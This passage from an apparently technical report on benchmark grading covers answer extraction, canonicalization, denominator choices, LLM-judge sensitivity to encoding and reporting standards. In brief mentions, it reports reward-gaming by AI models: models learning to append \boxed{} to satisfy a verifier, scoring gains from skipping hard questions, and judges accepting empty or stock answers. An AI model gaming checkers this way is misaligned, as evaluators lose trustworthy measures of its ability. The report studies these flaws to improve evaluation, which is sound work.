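| Primus-Merged | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

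The audit's standard is c/n, which is well justified because under c/v a model can raise its score by failing to answer hard questions. Yet in all 19 cases c/v was closer than c/n to the standardized score. This suggests that most of the unreadable answers came from models that could have answered, although the standardized score isn't the true score either. Neither policy repairs an extraction failure, since c/v assumes that the unreadable answers were as good as the readable ones and c/n assumes that they were all wrong.

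The same choice arises outside cybersecurity. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None showed the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. Of 51 scoring paths, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 absorbed them into the score, and nine logged them somewhere else. The researchers also compared two public sets of GPT-4o patches for SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-agent scaffold produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the Agentless scaffold produced none for four. Their scores differed by 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded. Counting a missing patch as a failure is easier to defend than doing the same for an answer that a program couldn't read, because a missing patch leaves the bug unfixed.

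### Which of the failures are encoding effects

The audit also compared written answers with probability scoring, the method at issue in the leaderboard's MMLU case. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with probabilities and 45.7% with written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with probabilities and 85.9% with written answers. The two methods collect different evidence from the model, so encoding alone doesn't explain the gaps. It probably explains most of Gemma-4's gap, because that model's written answers scored about 87% under the standardized pipeline. On the questions from MMLU, Qwen3.6 did better with probabilities (80.0% against 57.0%), so the method that favors a model on one benchmark can lower its score on another.

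The table sorts the main failures by cause. It includes CTI-Bench's lenient score for identifying attackers, which gives credit for naming a related hacker group.

| Failure | Largest effect | Same outputs compared | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match instead of prefix match | 79.7 points | Yes | Encoding of the answer |
| Last line instead of whole response | 30.4% of extractions differ | Yes | Encoding of the answer |
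| Letter taken from a repeated option list | 48 points (peer gap) | No | Encoding of the answer |
| Placeholder in the prompt | 90.9 points (peer gap) | No | Encoding of the question |
| Unreadable answers dropped | 99.8 points | Yes | Denominator policy |
| Newline stop | 85.9 points | No | Generation setting |
| Five-token limit | 81.1 points | No | Generation setting |
| Greedy decoding instead of sampling | 40.0 points | No | Generation setting |
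| Probabilities instead of written answers | 40.9 points | No | Scoring method |
| Credit for related attackers | 30 points | Yes | Credit rule |

These are the worst cases. The median effect of switching extraction rules, over the eight models affected, was only 1.3 points.

### Rankings before and after standardization

The standardized pipeline keeps the questions and reference answers but gives the nine settings the same values wherever the tasks allow. GPT-5.4 extracts and judges every answer. It is also one of the tested models, so Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade 437,508 stored responses, which were nearly all the responses from nine of the ten models. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself. Human reviewers found GPT-5.4's verdict correct in 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases.

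Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, while all four specialized cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places on the MMLU questions. The researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. They didn't generate the answers again, so this check accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not for variation between runs.

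The first column below gives Spearman's ρ between the original and standardized rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. To separate the causes of reordering, the researchers applied one plain extraction rule to both the old and new responses (second column), then compared that rule with the LLM judge on the new responses (third column).

| Benchmark | Original and standardized | New responses, same rule | New rule, same responses |
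|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (security questions) | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the prompts and inference settings reordered the models more than changing how the grader read their answers, so the rank shifts do not measure encoding effects. The third column may understate the role of extraction, since the new prompts probably produced tidier answers that any extraction rule can handle.

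The "original" rankings don't always follow the released pipelines. MMLU's official method compares probabilities, which the two hosted models don't provide, so that ranking uses written answers. The published probability scores for the eight open models also give a negative ρ, about −0.6, so the switch to written answers doesn't explain the negative correlation. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6's original score is the 85.9% it got without the newline stop. On SecEval, the published rank changes fit the scores only if GPT-5.4 has its repaired score of 81.4%. With the 0.3% from the released settings, it would have moved from last place to first, and all ten models would have shifted by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

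Berriche and colleagues name four standard choices that others could reasonably make differently: using an LLM to extract answers, the denominator, partial credit, and scoring written answers rather than probabilities. They chose cybersecurity partly because its structured answers make faults unusually easy to see. The same kinds of fault may well occur in other fields, but the audit does not estimate how often.

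### Whether scores reproduce in other domains

Public records rarely contain enough information to check benchmark scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Among all combinations with more than one reporter, the share was 7.2%. The threshold ignores sampling error. The records also seldom show why two scores differ, since 95.6% of results omit the output limit and 93.9% omit the temperature.

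Re-implementations give mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) rebuilt 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM harness and compared its scores with HELM's. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 for the ten benchmarks the study kept and 0.25 for the four it excluded, where models' failure to follow instructions drove the scores. These averages are rough because only three models appear in both the study's results and HELM's. With three models and no ties, the correlation on any one benchmark can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

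Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with the official ones. Most of the large differences had causes other than how a grader read an answer. On one benchmark, a data library had changed the row order, so the same recipe selected different test items. On another, Pythia's official responses were empty and scored zero, while the rerun responses contained text and scored slightly above zero. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with random sampling.

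They also found two programs that use the same name for different quantities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values being better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction loss and N is the length of the text. One program counts the length in tokens and the other in words. For Llama 2 7B, the same loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 when counting tokens and 8.79 when counting words.

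Some scores do reproduce. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran mental-health benchmarks in a new framework and got nearly identical results when it kept both the tested model and the original GPT-4o judge. Masters and colleagues re-scored stored outputs under pairs of public rules, and the scores changed by 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Scores from four graders of BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark with short answers, differed by up to 4.2 points. The largest gaps, 16.9 points on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and 20.9 on the machine-learning benchmark MLE-Bench, came from rules that define success differently, so they aren't encoding effects.

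Comparisons of single runs also need an estimate of rerun noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent's behavior varied between runs, and the evaluator also wrote new grading criteria each time. With that much noise, two runs of the same configuration would differ by more than 15 points about one time in 20. A ten-point gap between two harnesses on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that their pipelines differ.

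### Differences between agent scaffolds

Agent benchmarks show gaps of a similar size when the agent scaffold changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the scaffold a "harness" in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 percentage points apart when they all used the standard scaffold.

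The paper argues that such scores shouldn't count as properties of the model alone. That is a fair objection to many rankings, but it isn't evidence of a grading error. A better scaffold changes what the model does, for example by letting it search the code or run the tests before it submits. Because the two sets of patches differ in content, the gap in scores isn't an encoding effect and may reflect a real difference in how many patches are correct.

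Encoding can still add to the gap between two scaffolds if one has the model write the patch itself and the other computes it from the edited files, since only the model-written patch might be malformed. Re-scoring the stored patches with a more tolerant harness would show how much of the gap comes from malformed patches.

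## Standardizing and reporting the encoding

Evaluators can re-score outputs only if they kept them, so a grading pipeline should save each reply before any step changes it, then work on copies. Berriche and colleagues built their standardized pipeline this way. For every question, it saves the raw reply, the extracted answer and the score, along with the settings that produced them.

### Six steps from reply to verdict

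For questions with a reference answer, the grading can follow a fixed order:

1. Store the raw output and the reason that generation stopped.
2. Remove the reasoning. If the closing marker is missing, record the reply as truncated instead of searching unfinished reasoning for an answer.
3. Extract the answer and record which part of the reply it came from.
4. Parse the extracted string into a data structure, such as a number, a list or a grid of cells.
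5. Write that structure out in canonical form.
6. Compare the result with the reference, or insert it into the judge's prompt.

An extractor that recognizes bold labels returns `$\dfrac{1}{2}$` from the earlier coin answer, `**Answer:** $\dfrac{1}{2}$`. The parser reads this as a fraction with numerator 1 and denominator 2, and the last conversion writes it as `1/2`. The reference `0.5` goes through the same steps and also becomes `1/2`, so a plain string comparison accepts the answer.

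Parsing has to come before any aggressive clean-up because a parser needs the decimal point in 1.5 to work out the value, after which it can discard the original spelling. The SQuAD script deletes the point first, so 1.5 becomes 15.

Each step needs its own failure label, because a truncated reply, a missing answer and an unparseable answer have different remedies. The pipeline should stop at the first failure, because some judges accept empty or meaningless answers. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Llama-3-70B passed single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o passed them 14.6% of the time. If the extractor returns nothing, or only punctuation, a program should mark the item invalid without calling the judge.

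Evaluators can check the whole sequence before grading any model by submitting each reference answer as if a model had written it. Every reference should pass, but Hugging Face found that a standard harness accepted only about 94% of its own, so the check is worth the few minutes it takes.

### Canonical forms by type of content

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, can encode "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look the same on a screen, but exact match treats them as different. Unicode's normalization form C (NFC) converts both to the single character. Line endings also need a rule, since Windows programs traditionally end a line with two characters and Unix programs with one. Using NFC and ending lines with a single line-feed character is a safe minimum for most text. NFC keeps the mathematical minus sign and the keyboard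 hyphen as different characters, so a pipeline that grades numbers also needs a rule to convert one to the other.

**Numbers and LaTeX.** The parser can convert ordinary decimals, fractions and LaTeX fractions to exact fractions in lowest terms. It should drop commas only where they separate groups of three digits, so `1,234` becomes 1234 but `3,14` stays unparsed unless the benchmark explicitly allows decimal commas. Any tolerance should come from the question. If the question asks for two decimal places, a difference of up to 0.005 is reasonable, but counts should match exactly to avoid the off-by-one errors that Xin found. More complicated expressions have no general canonical form, so the checker has to compare them symbolically and log timeouts separately from wrong answers.

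**JSON.** RFC 8785, an internet specification published in 2020, defines a canonical form for JSON. It removes optional spaces, sorts the keys, and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. For example, it converts

`{"teams": ["Oslo", "Bergen"], "goals": 2.0}`

to

`{"goals":2,"teams":["Oslo","Bergen"]}`

RFC 8785 preserves the order of lists because it can carry meaning in JSON. If a benchmark treats a list as an unordered set, the pipeline has to sort it first. RFC 8785 also leaves the characters in strings unchanged, so Unicode normalization to NFC has to be a separate step. The specification doesn't allow repeated keys, and the pipeline should reject an object that has them before a parser silently keeps only the last value.

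A separate parser for each format can convert HTML, Markdown and LaTeX tables to the same grid, where each position holds a cell's text and an identifier for that cell. If the heading "Score" spans two columns, both positions contain "Score" with the same identifier. If a Markdown table repeats the heading in two cells, the identifiers differ. A grader that tests values can ignore the identifiers and treat the two tables as equal, while one that tests structure can compare the identifiers. The pipeline can then write the grid as JSON for a program, or as HTML for a judge that has to see merged cells.

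**Code.** When tests exist, the pipeline should run them. When it has to compare or display the program text, it can use an automatic formatter or a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure without its layout. Python's syntax tree drops comments, spacing and the choice between single and double quotation marks. A formatter keeps comments but may lay out the same program in different ways. The Python formatter Black normally splits a list over several lines if the author left a comma after the last item, but may keep it on one line otherwise. The tree is therefore better for comparing programs. It also suits a judge that rates only correctness, since Moon and colleagues found that comments can sway such judges, but a judge of readability needs the comments. The pipeline can standardize a patch by applying it to the original files and computing a new diff with one fixed tool.

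A transcript renderer should be deterministic, so that the same log always produces the same prompt. The common format in LiteTrajEval, by Phan and colleagues, is a good starting point. It gives each step an identifier, a type, a status, an input and an output. A renderer based on it should print empty fields as "empty" and check that the prompt contains the same number of tool calls as the log. That check would have caught the missing calls that Xia and colleagues found. The renderer should also record any cuts. Phan and colleagues' procedure ends with a hard cut if the text is still over budget after selective shortening, and a judge can't tell from the remaining text what was removed.

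### Errors that a canonical form can introduce

Canonicalization can merge answers that differ. Unicode's stronger normalization form, NFKC, replaces characters with plainer equivalents, which turns 10² into 102. Converting text to lowercase makes 5 MW (megawatts) the same as 5 mW (milliwatts), though they differ by a factor of a billion. RFC 8785 treats numbers as standard 64-bit floating-point values, which can't represent every large integer. For example, the account number 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992, so a benchmark should require long identifiers to be strings.

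Transcripts carry a similar risk. To find recurring error patterns, Phan and colleagues replace details such as timestamps, file paths and request identifiers with common forms before a language model writes the status rules. This is harmless for finding patterns, but if a renderer did the same to the judge's prompt, refunds to orders A17 and A71 would look the same, and the judge couldn't detect that the agent had refunded the wrong customer.

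Evaluators can guard against such mistakes with test cases, as software developers do. For each type of content, they write pairs that must become identical and pairs that must remain different, and they run these tests after every change to the code.

| Content | Must become identical | Must stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "é" as one character and as two | 10² and 102 |
| Numbers | `0.5` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` | 3.14 and 314 |
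| JSON | Two orders of the same keys | Home and away teams swapped |
| Tables | One grid in HTML and in Markdown | 1.12 under "2024" and 1.12 under "2025" |
| Code | `'a'` and `"a"` | `return s` inside a loop and after it |
| Transcripts | One tool call logged by two agent systems | Refunds to orders A17 and A71 |

Gupta and Joshi recommend testing false positives and false negatives separately, as these two columns do. A normalizer can pass every test in the middle column by mapping all answers to the same string.

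Canonicalization can also hide whether the model followed the requested format. For example, a model asked for a date as year-month-day might write "5 March 2026". A date parser converts this to `2026-03-05`, which matches the reference, so the model gets full credit although it ignored the instruction. The solution is to score format and content separately, with one program checking the raw string against the requested format and another checking the content of the canonical form.

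The hardest problem to notice is a grading pipeline that works better for some models than others. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. One puts its answers in `\boxed{}`, and the parser reads 99% of them. The other writes "so the result is" before its answers, and the parser reads 90%. They score 79.2% and 72.0%, although they are equally accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which models gained this advantage during training by learning to append `\boxed{}` to satisfy Math-Verify.

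A developer can also cause the imbalance by accident. A team that improves its extractor by reading only its own model's rejected answers will fit the extractor to that model's habits. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to tune prompts and settings on items excluded from the final score. The same rule should apply to extractors, and the tuning outputs should come from every model in the comparison. If one model has a higher invalid-response rate than the others, that is a reason to read its invalid replies before publishing a ranking.

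### One form, several forms or an LLM extractor

Evaluators have three main ways to deal with encoding, and the best choice depends on what they are grading.

| Strategy | Suited to | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One canonical form | Numbers, JSON, simple tables | Writing and testing a parser | Fails on anything the parser can't read |
| Several encodings, with the spread of scores | LLM judges of tables, prose or transcripts | One more grading run per encoding | Doesn't show which score is right |
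| LLM extraction | Answers in free text | One model call per answer | The extractor can make its own mistakes |

A single canonical form gives the most reproducible result because anyone with the stored outputs and the code can recompute the score with little effort. Choosing the form is difficult when the grader is a language model. If a judge passes more answers in Markdown than in HTML, using Markdown throughout removes the inconsistency between models but leaves the judge's bias in every score.

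Scoring under several encodings shows how large that bias is. FormatSpread, a method published in 2023, does this for prompts by testing a sample of plausible layouts of each one and reporting the range of accuracy. A grading pipeline could do the same by showing each answer to the judge in Markdown, HTML and plain text, then publishing the lowest and highest scores along with the main one.

The range of scores across encodings grows with the number of encodings, even when the choice of encoding has no effect. If a judge's score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between the highest and lowest of three runs will average about 0.85 points. Evaluators should therefore choose the encodings in advance and compare the range with that of the same number of reruns using one encoding. They should also leave out encodings that lose content, such as Markdown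 for tables with merged cells.

An LLM extractor, like the one in the cybersecurity audit, can find an answer wherever the model put it. The main risk is that the extractor does some of the solving itself. If a reply ends with "so x is 84 divided by 2", the extractor might return 42, which the tested model never gave. A program can catch this by checking that the extracted string appears word for word in the reply. The extractor's prompt should also leave out the reference answer, which could influence what it extracts.

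An extractor that runs on a company's servers may also become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of a Gemini Pro judge, but the older one was withdrawn during the study. If that happens, an evaluator who has stored every extracted answer can re-score them, but can't use the same extractor on a new model's outputs.

A pipeline can also combine these strategies by applying a strict parser first and sending only the failures to an LLM, as in the hybrid checker of Huang and colleagues. The evaluator should then report how many of each model's answers went to the LLM, because a model with more such answers will be more exposed to the LLM's extraction mistakes.

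### Measuring a judge's sensitivity to encoding

Testing one judge requires a set of items, at least two encodings and repeated calls. Suppose an evaluator has 400 stored answers that contain tables. A program converts each table to a grid and writes it in both Markdown and HTML, leaving out any table that Markdown can't express. The judge grades each version five times, so the test takes 400 × 2 × 5 = 4,000 calls. A third encoding would add 2,000 calls.

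For each item, the evaluator compares each of the five Markdown verdicts with each of the five HTML verdicts, which gives 25 pairs. The item's flip rate is the share of these pairs that disagree. Rerun noise is the share of the ten pairs within each encoding that disagree, averaged over the two encodings. Ayyagari also computes rerun noise from all pairs of runs.

An answer that passes all five gradings in Markdown and three of five in HTML has a flip rate of 0.40, because 10 of the 25 cross-format pairs disagree. The rerun noise is 0 in Markdown and 0.60 in HTML, where 6 of the 10 pairs of gradings disagree, for an average of 0.30. Subtracting that average from the flip rate gives an excess flip rate of 0.10. The table shows invented results for all 400 items.

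| Passes in Markdown | Passes in HTML | Items | Flip rate | Rerun noise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 220 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| All items | | 400 | 9.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

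The evaluator should keep negative values. When encoding has no effect on an item, its excess still varies above and below zero by chance, so replacing negative values with zero would bias the average upward.

The confidence interval is based on the variation between items. The 400 excess values have a standard deviation of 0.221, so the standard error is 0.221 / √400, or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 7.1%, which is strong evidence that the format affects this judge. Treating the 4,000 calls as independent would make the interval too narrow, because five verdicts on the same answer tend to be similar. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* contains a similar warning about repeated outputs from a tested model.

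Adding items usually improves the estimate more than adding reruns does. Doubling the items to 800 would shrink the interval by about 30%, while more reruns reduce only the variation caused by the judge's inconsistency. The method needs at least two runs per encoding, and Ayyagari recommends five or more for published leaderboards.

He also recommends splitting rerun noise into the share of items on which the judge ever changes its verdict and the average disagreement on those items. In the invented data, the judge changes its verdict on 5% of items in Markdown and 10% in HTML, and the average disagreement on those items is 0.60 in both formats. Multiplying the two gives rerun noise of 3% in Markdown and 6% in HTML, so the extra noise in HTML comes entirely from the judge changing its verdict on more items. The share of items with changed verdicts rises with the number of reruns, so two judges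 can be compared on it only if both were rerun the same number of times.

Caching can inflate the excess attributed to encoding. Stored replies hide some of the rerun noise, but the Markdown and HTML prompts are different strings and don't share a stored reply. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless random string to each prompt to prevent caching. That string is a small change to the input, so it should appear in the calls for both encodings.

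A rule-based checker gives the same verdict each time it grades the same input, apart from timeouts, so one run per encoding is enough and the flip rate needs no correction.

### The effect on scores and rankings

With the same invented data, the model's average pass rate is 67.0% in Markdown and 62.0% in HTML, a difference of 5.0 points (95% interval 2.7 to 7.3). The evaluator should report this difference along with the excess flip rate, since verdicts can flip often without changing the average.

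Suppose a second model scores 64.5% in Markdown and 64.0% in HTML on the same 400 questions. The first model then leads by 2.5 points in one format and trails by 2.0 in the other. If the judge gives the two models different verdicts on 20% of the questions, the standard error of a lead is about 2.2 points, so neither lead is reliable. A reliable lead would have to exceed roughly 4.4 points, or two standard errors.

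The 4.5-point change in the gap is easier to establish because it compares each answer with itself across formats. The first model's difference between formats has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the second model's is 0.8, and the two are independent, the interval for the change runs from 1.7 to 7.3 points. The report should therefore state that the table format changes the gap between these models, and that the benchmark is too small to show which model is better in either format.

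For a longer ranking, Ayyagari redraws the prompts at random 20,000 times, picks one judge run for each, and counts how often each pair of neighbors in the ranking keeps its order. He calls two neighbors indistinguishable if their order holds in fewer than 95% of the draws. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine neighboring pairs were indistinguishable, depending on the benchmark. Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of prompts, so it would remain even with a perfectly consistent judge. An evaluator could extend the method by computing the ranking under every encoding in each draw.

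Such a test shows that verdicts depend on format but not which verdicts are right. To find out, the evaluator can have people label items, starting with the 60 on which the verdicts varied. Labelling only those would miss errors that the judge makes in both formats, so a random sample of the other 340 also needs human labels, in line with NAAIMES's advice to check automated graders against people on a representative sample.

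### A reporting list

A line of settings next to the score, like the one SacreBLEU prints, might read as follows for a mathematics benchmark:

`extract=last-boxed/2.1; canon=fraction/1.4; judge=none; denominator=all; invalid=2.4%`

The line is useful only if readers can get the code behind each name. A full report would include:

- **The extractor and judge.** Readers need runnable code for the extractor and the full prompts for any language model, with its exact version and sampling settings. A description in words isn't enough, because it may not match the released program, as happened with CyberMetric.
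- **The serializer.** This covers the name, version and settings of the code that writes the canonical form or renders the transcript. The report should also include its test cases and any length limit.
- **Invalid responses and the denominator.** The rate should appear for each model, broken down by cause, along with the rule for counting such responses. AthenaBench drops unreadable severity codes from one of its tasks. When Berriche and colleagues kept them and gave each the largest possible error, the scores of nine of the ten models fell, by a median of 55.9 points.
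- **Rerun noise.** The report should give the number of repeated calls and, for an LLM judge, the excess flip rate for at least one alternative encoding.
- **Raw outputs and verdicts.** For each item, the evaluator should keep the reply, the extracted answer, the judge's full reply and the parsed verdict, so that others can re-score every step.
- **The meaning of the score.** A reader has to know whether format counts and whether higher or lower is better. CTI-Bench reports the average error on severity codes, and AthenaBench converts a similar error to a percentage where higher is better. This difference in scoring moves some models by up to five places.

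Gupta and Joshi add that researchers should report how often the checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, measured on the outputs of the model under test. For a checker that supplies training rewards, they recommend measuring at the start and end of training, because the way the model writes answers changes during training. They also ask researchers to name the training grader and the final evaluation grader separately.

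The list is long, but most of it takes little extra work because the pipeline already produces the outputs and verdicts, and the code already exists. The main expense is rerunning an LLM judge, which can be limited by testing on a few hundred items.

### Shared formats and official guidance

Several groups have begun to standardize evaluation records. Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, stores each result as a JSON record that lists who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. A companion file can hold the prompt, output, reference and score for each item. By May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results.

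The designers kept the required fields to a minimum so that they could include old and incomplete results. A record can therefore be valid without the companion file or the generation settings, and many records lack them. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, 23% the output limit and 27% the service that ran the model. Most of the collection comes from academic papers, which rarely contain this information in machine-readable form.

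Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps a richer log that includes the task, dataset, software versions, generation settings, scores and a full record of each sample. When the judge model and its prompt template are in the log, the Every Eval Ever converter copies both into the shared record. The converter also keeps token counts, error messages and the reason generation stopped, which would help distinguish a truncated reply from a wrong one.

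The conversion can add a grading step. If an Inspect log has no score for an item, the converter compares the output with the reference. For HELM logs, it uses the exact-match result if there is one and otherwise compares the output with the correct references. An item's correctness label can therefore come from a simple comparison that the original benchmark didn't use. Anyone who re-analyzes these files should check whether the per-item labels add up to the published score.

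Official guidance is newer and more general. NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary, and NIST asked readers to identify any missing ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) includes its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents.

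NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about records. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and keeping the logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also recommends recording the code version, prompt templates and scoring configuration, labeling debugging runs separately from final ones, and reading the transcripts of failed runs for problems such as formatting errors. The table compares this advice with the recommendations of Berriche and colleagues and the contents of Every Eval Ever.

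| Item | Berriche and colleagues | Every Eval Ever | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor or judge prompt | Executable extractor or judge | Judge model and prompt, if the source log has them | Code version, prompt templates and scoring configuration |
| Invalid responses and denominator | Both | Readers may be able to work them out from the per-item file | Not mentioned |
| Rerun noise of the grader | Fixed judge settings and rank stability | Repeated runs can appear as separate records | Caution about graders that vary; no measurement specified |
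| Raw outputs | Recommended | Optional | Recommended, including judge logs |

NAAIMES doesn't discuss canonicalization or answer extraction. An evaluator could follow all its advice, use the same grader for every model and still publish a ranking in which one model loses points because of how it writes fractions. Someone else could find the error in the saved logs, but only if they thought to look. NAAIMES also excludes agent evaluations, so it doesn't cover how to render a transcript for a judge.

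Publishing outputs in full also has risks. Developers may accidentally train on benchmark questions and answers that appear online, and NAAIMES notes that keeping them private reduces this risk. Some outputs are also unsafe to release. Berriche and colleagues export their total scores and pipeline settings to Every Eval Ever but withhold the content of individual questions for ethical reasons. Evaluators who withhold text can still publish an identifier, a verdict and a failure label for each item, and give the text to auditors who agree to keep it private.
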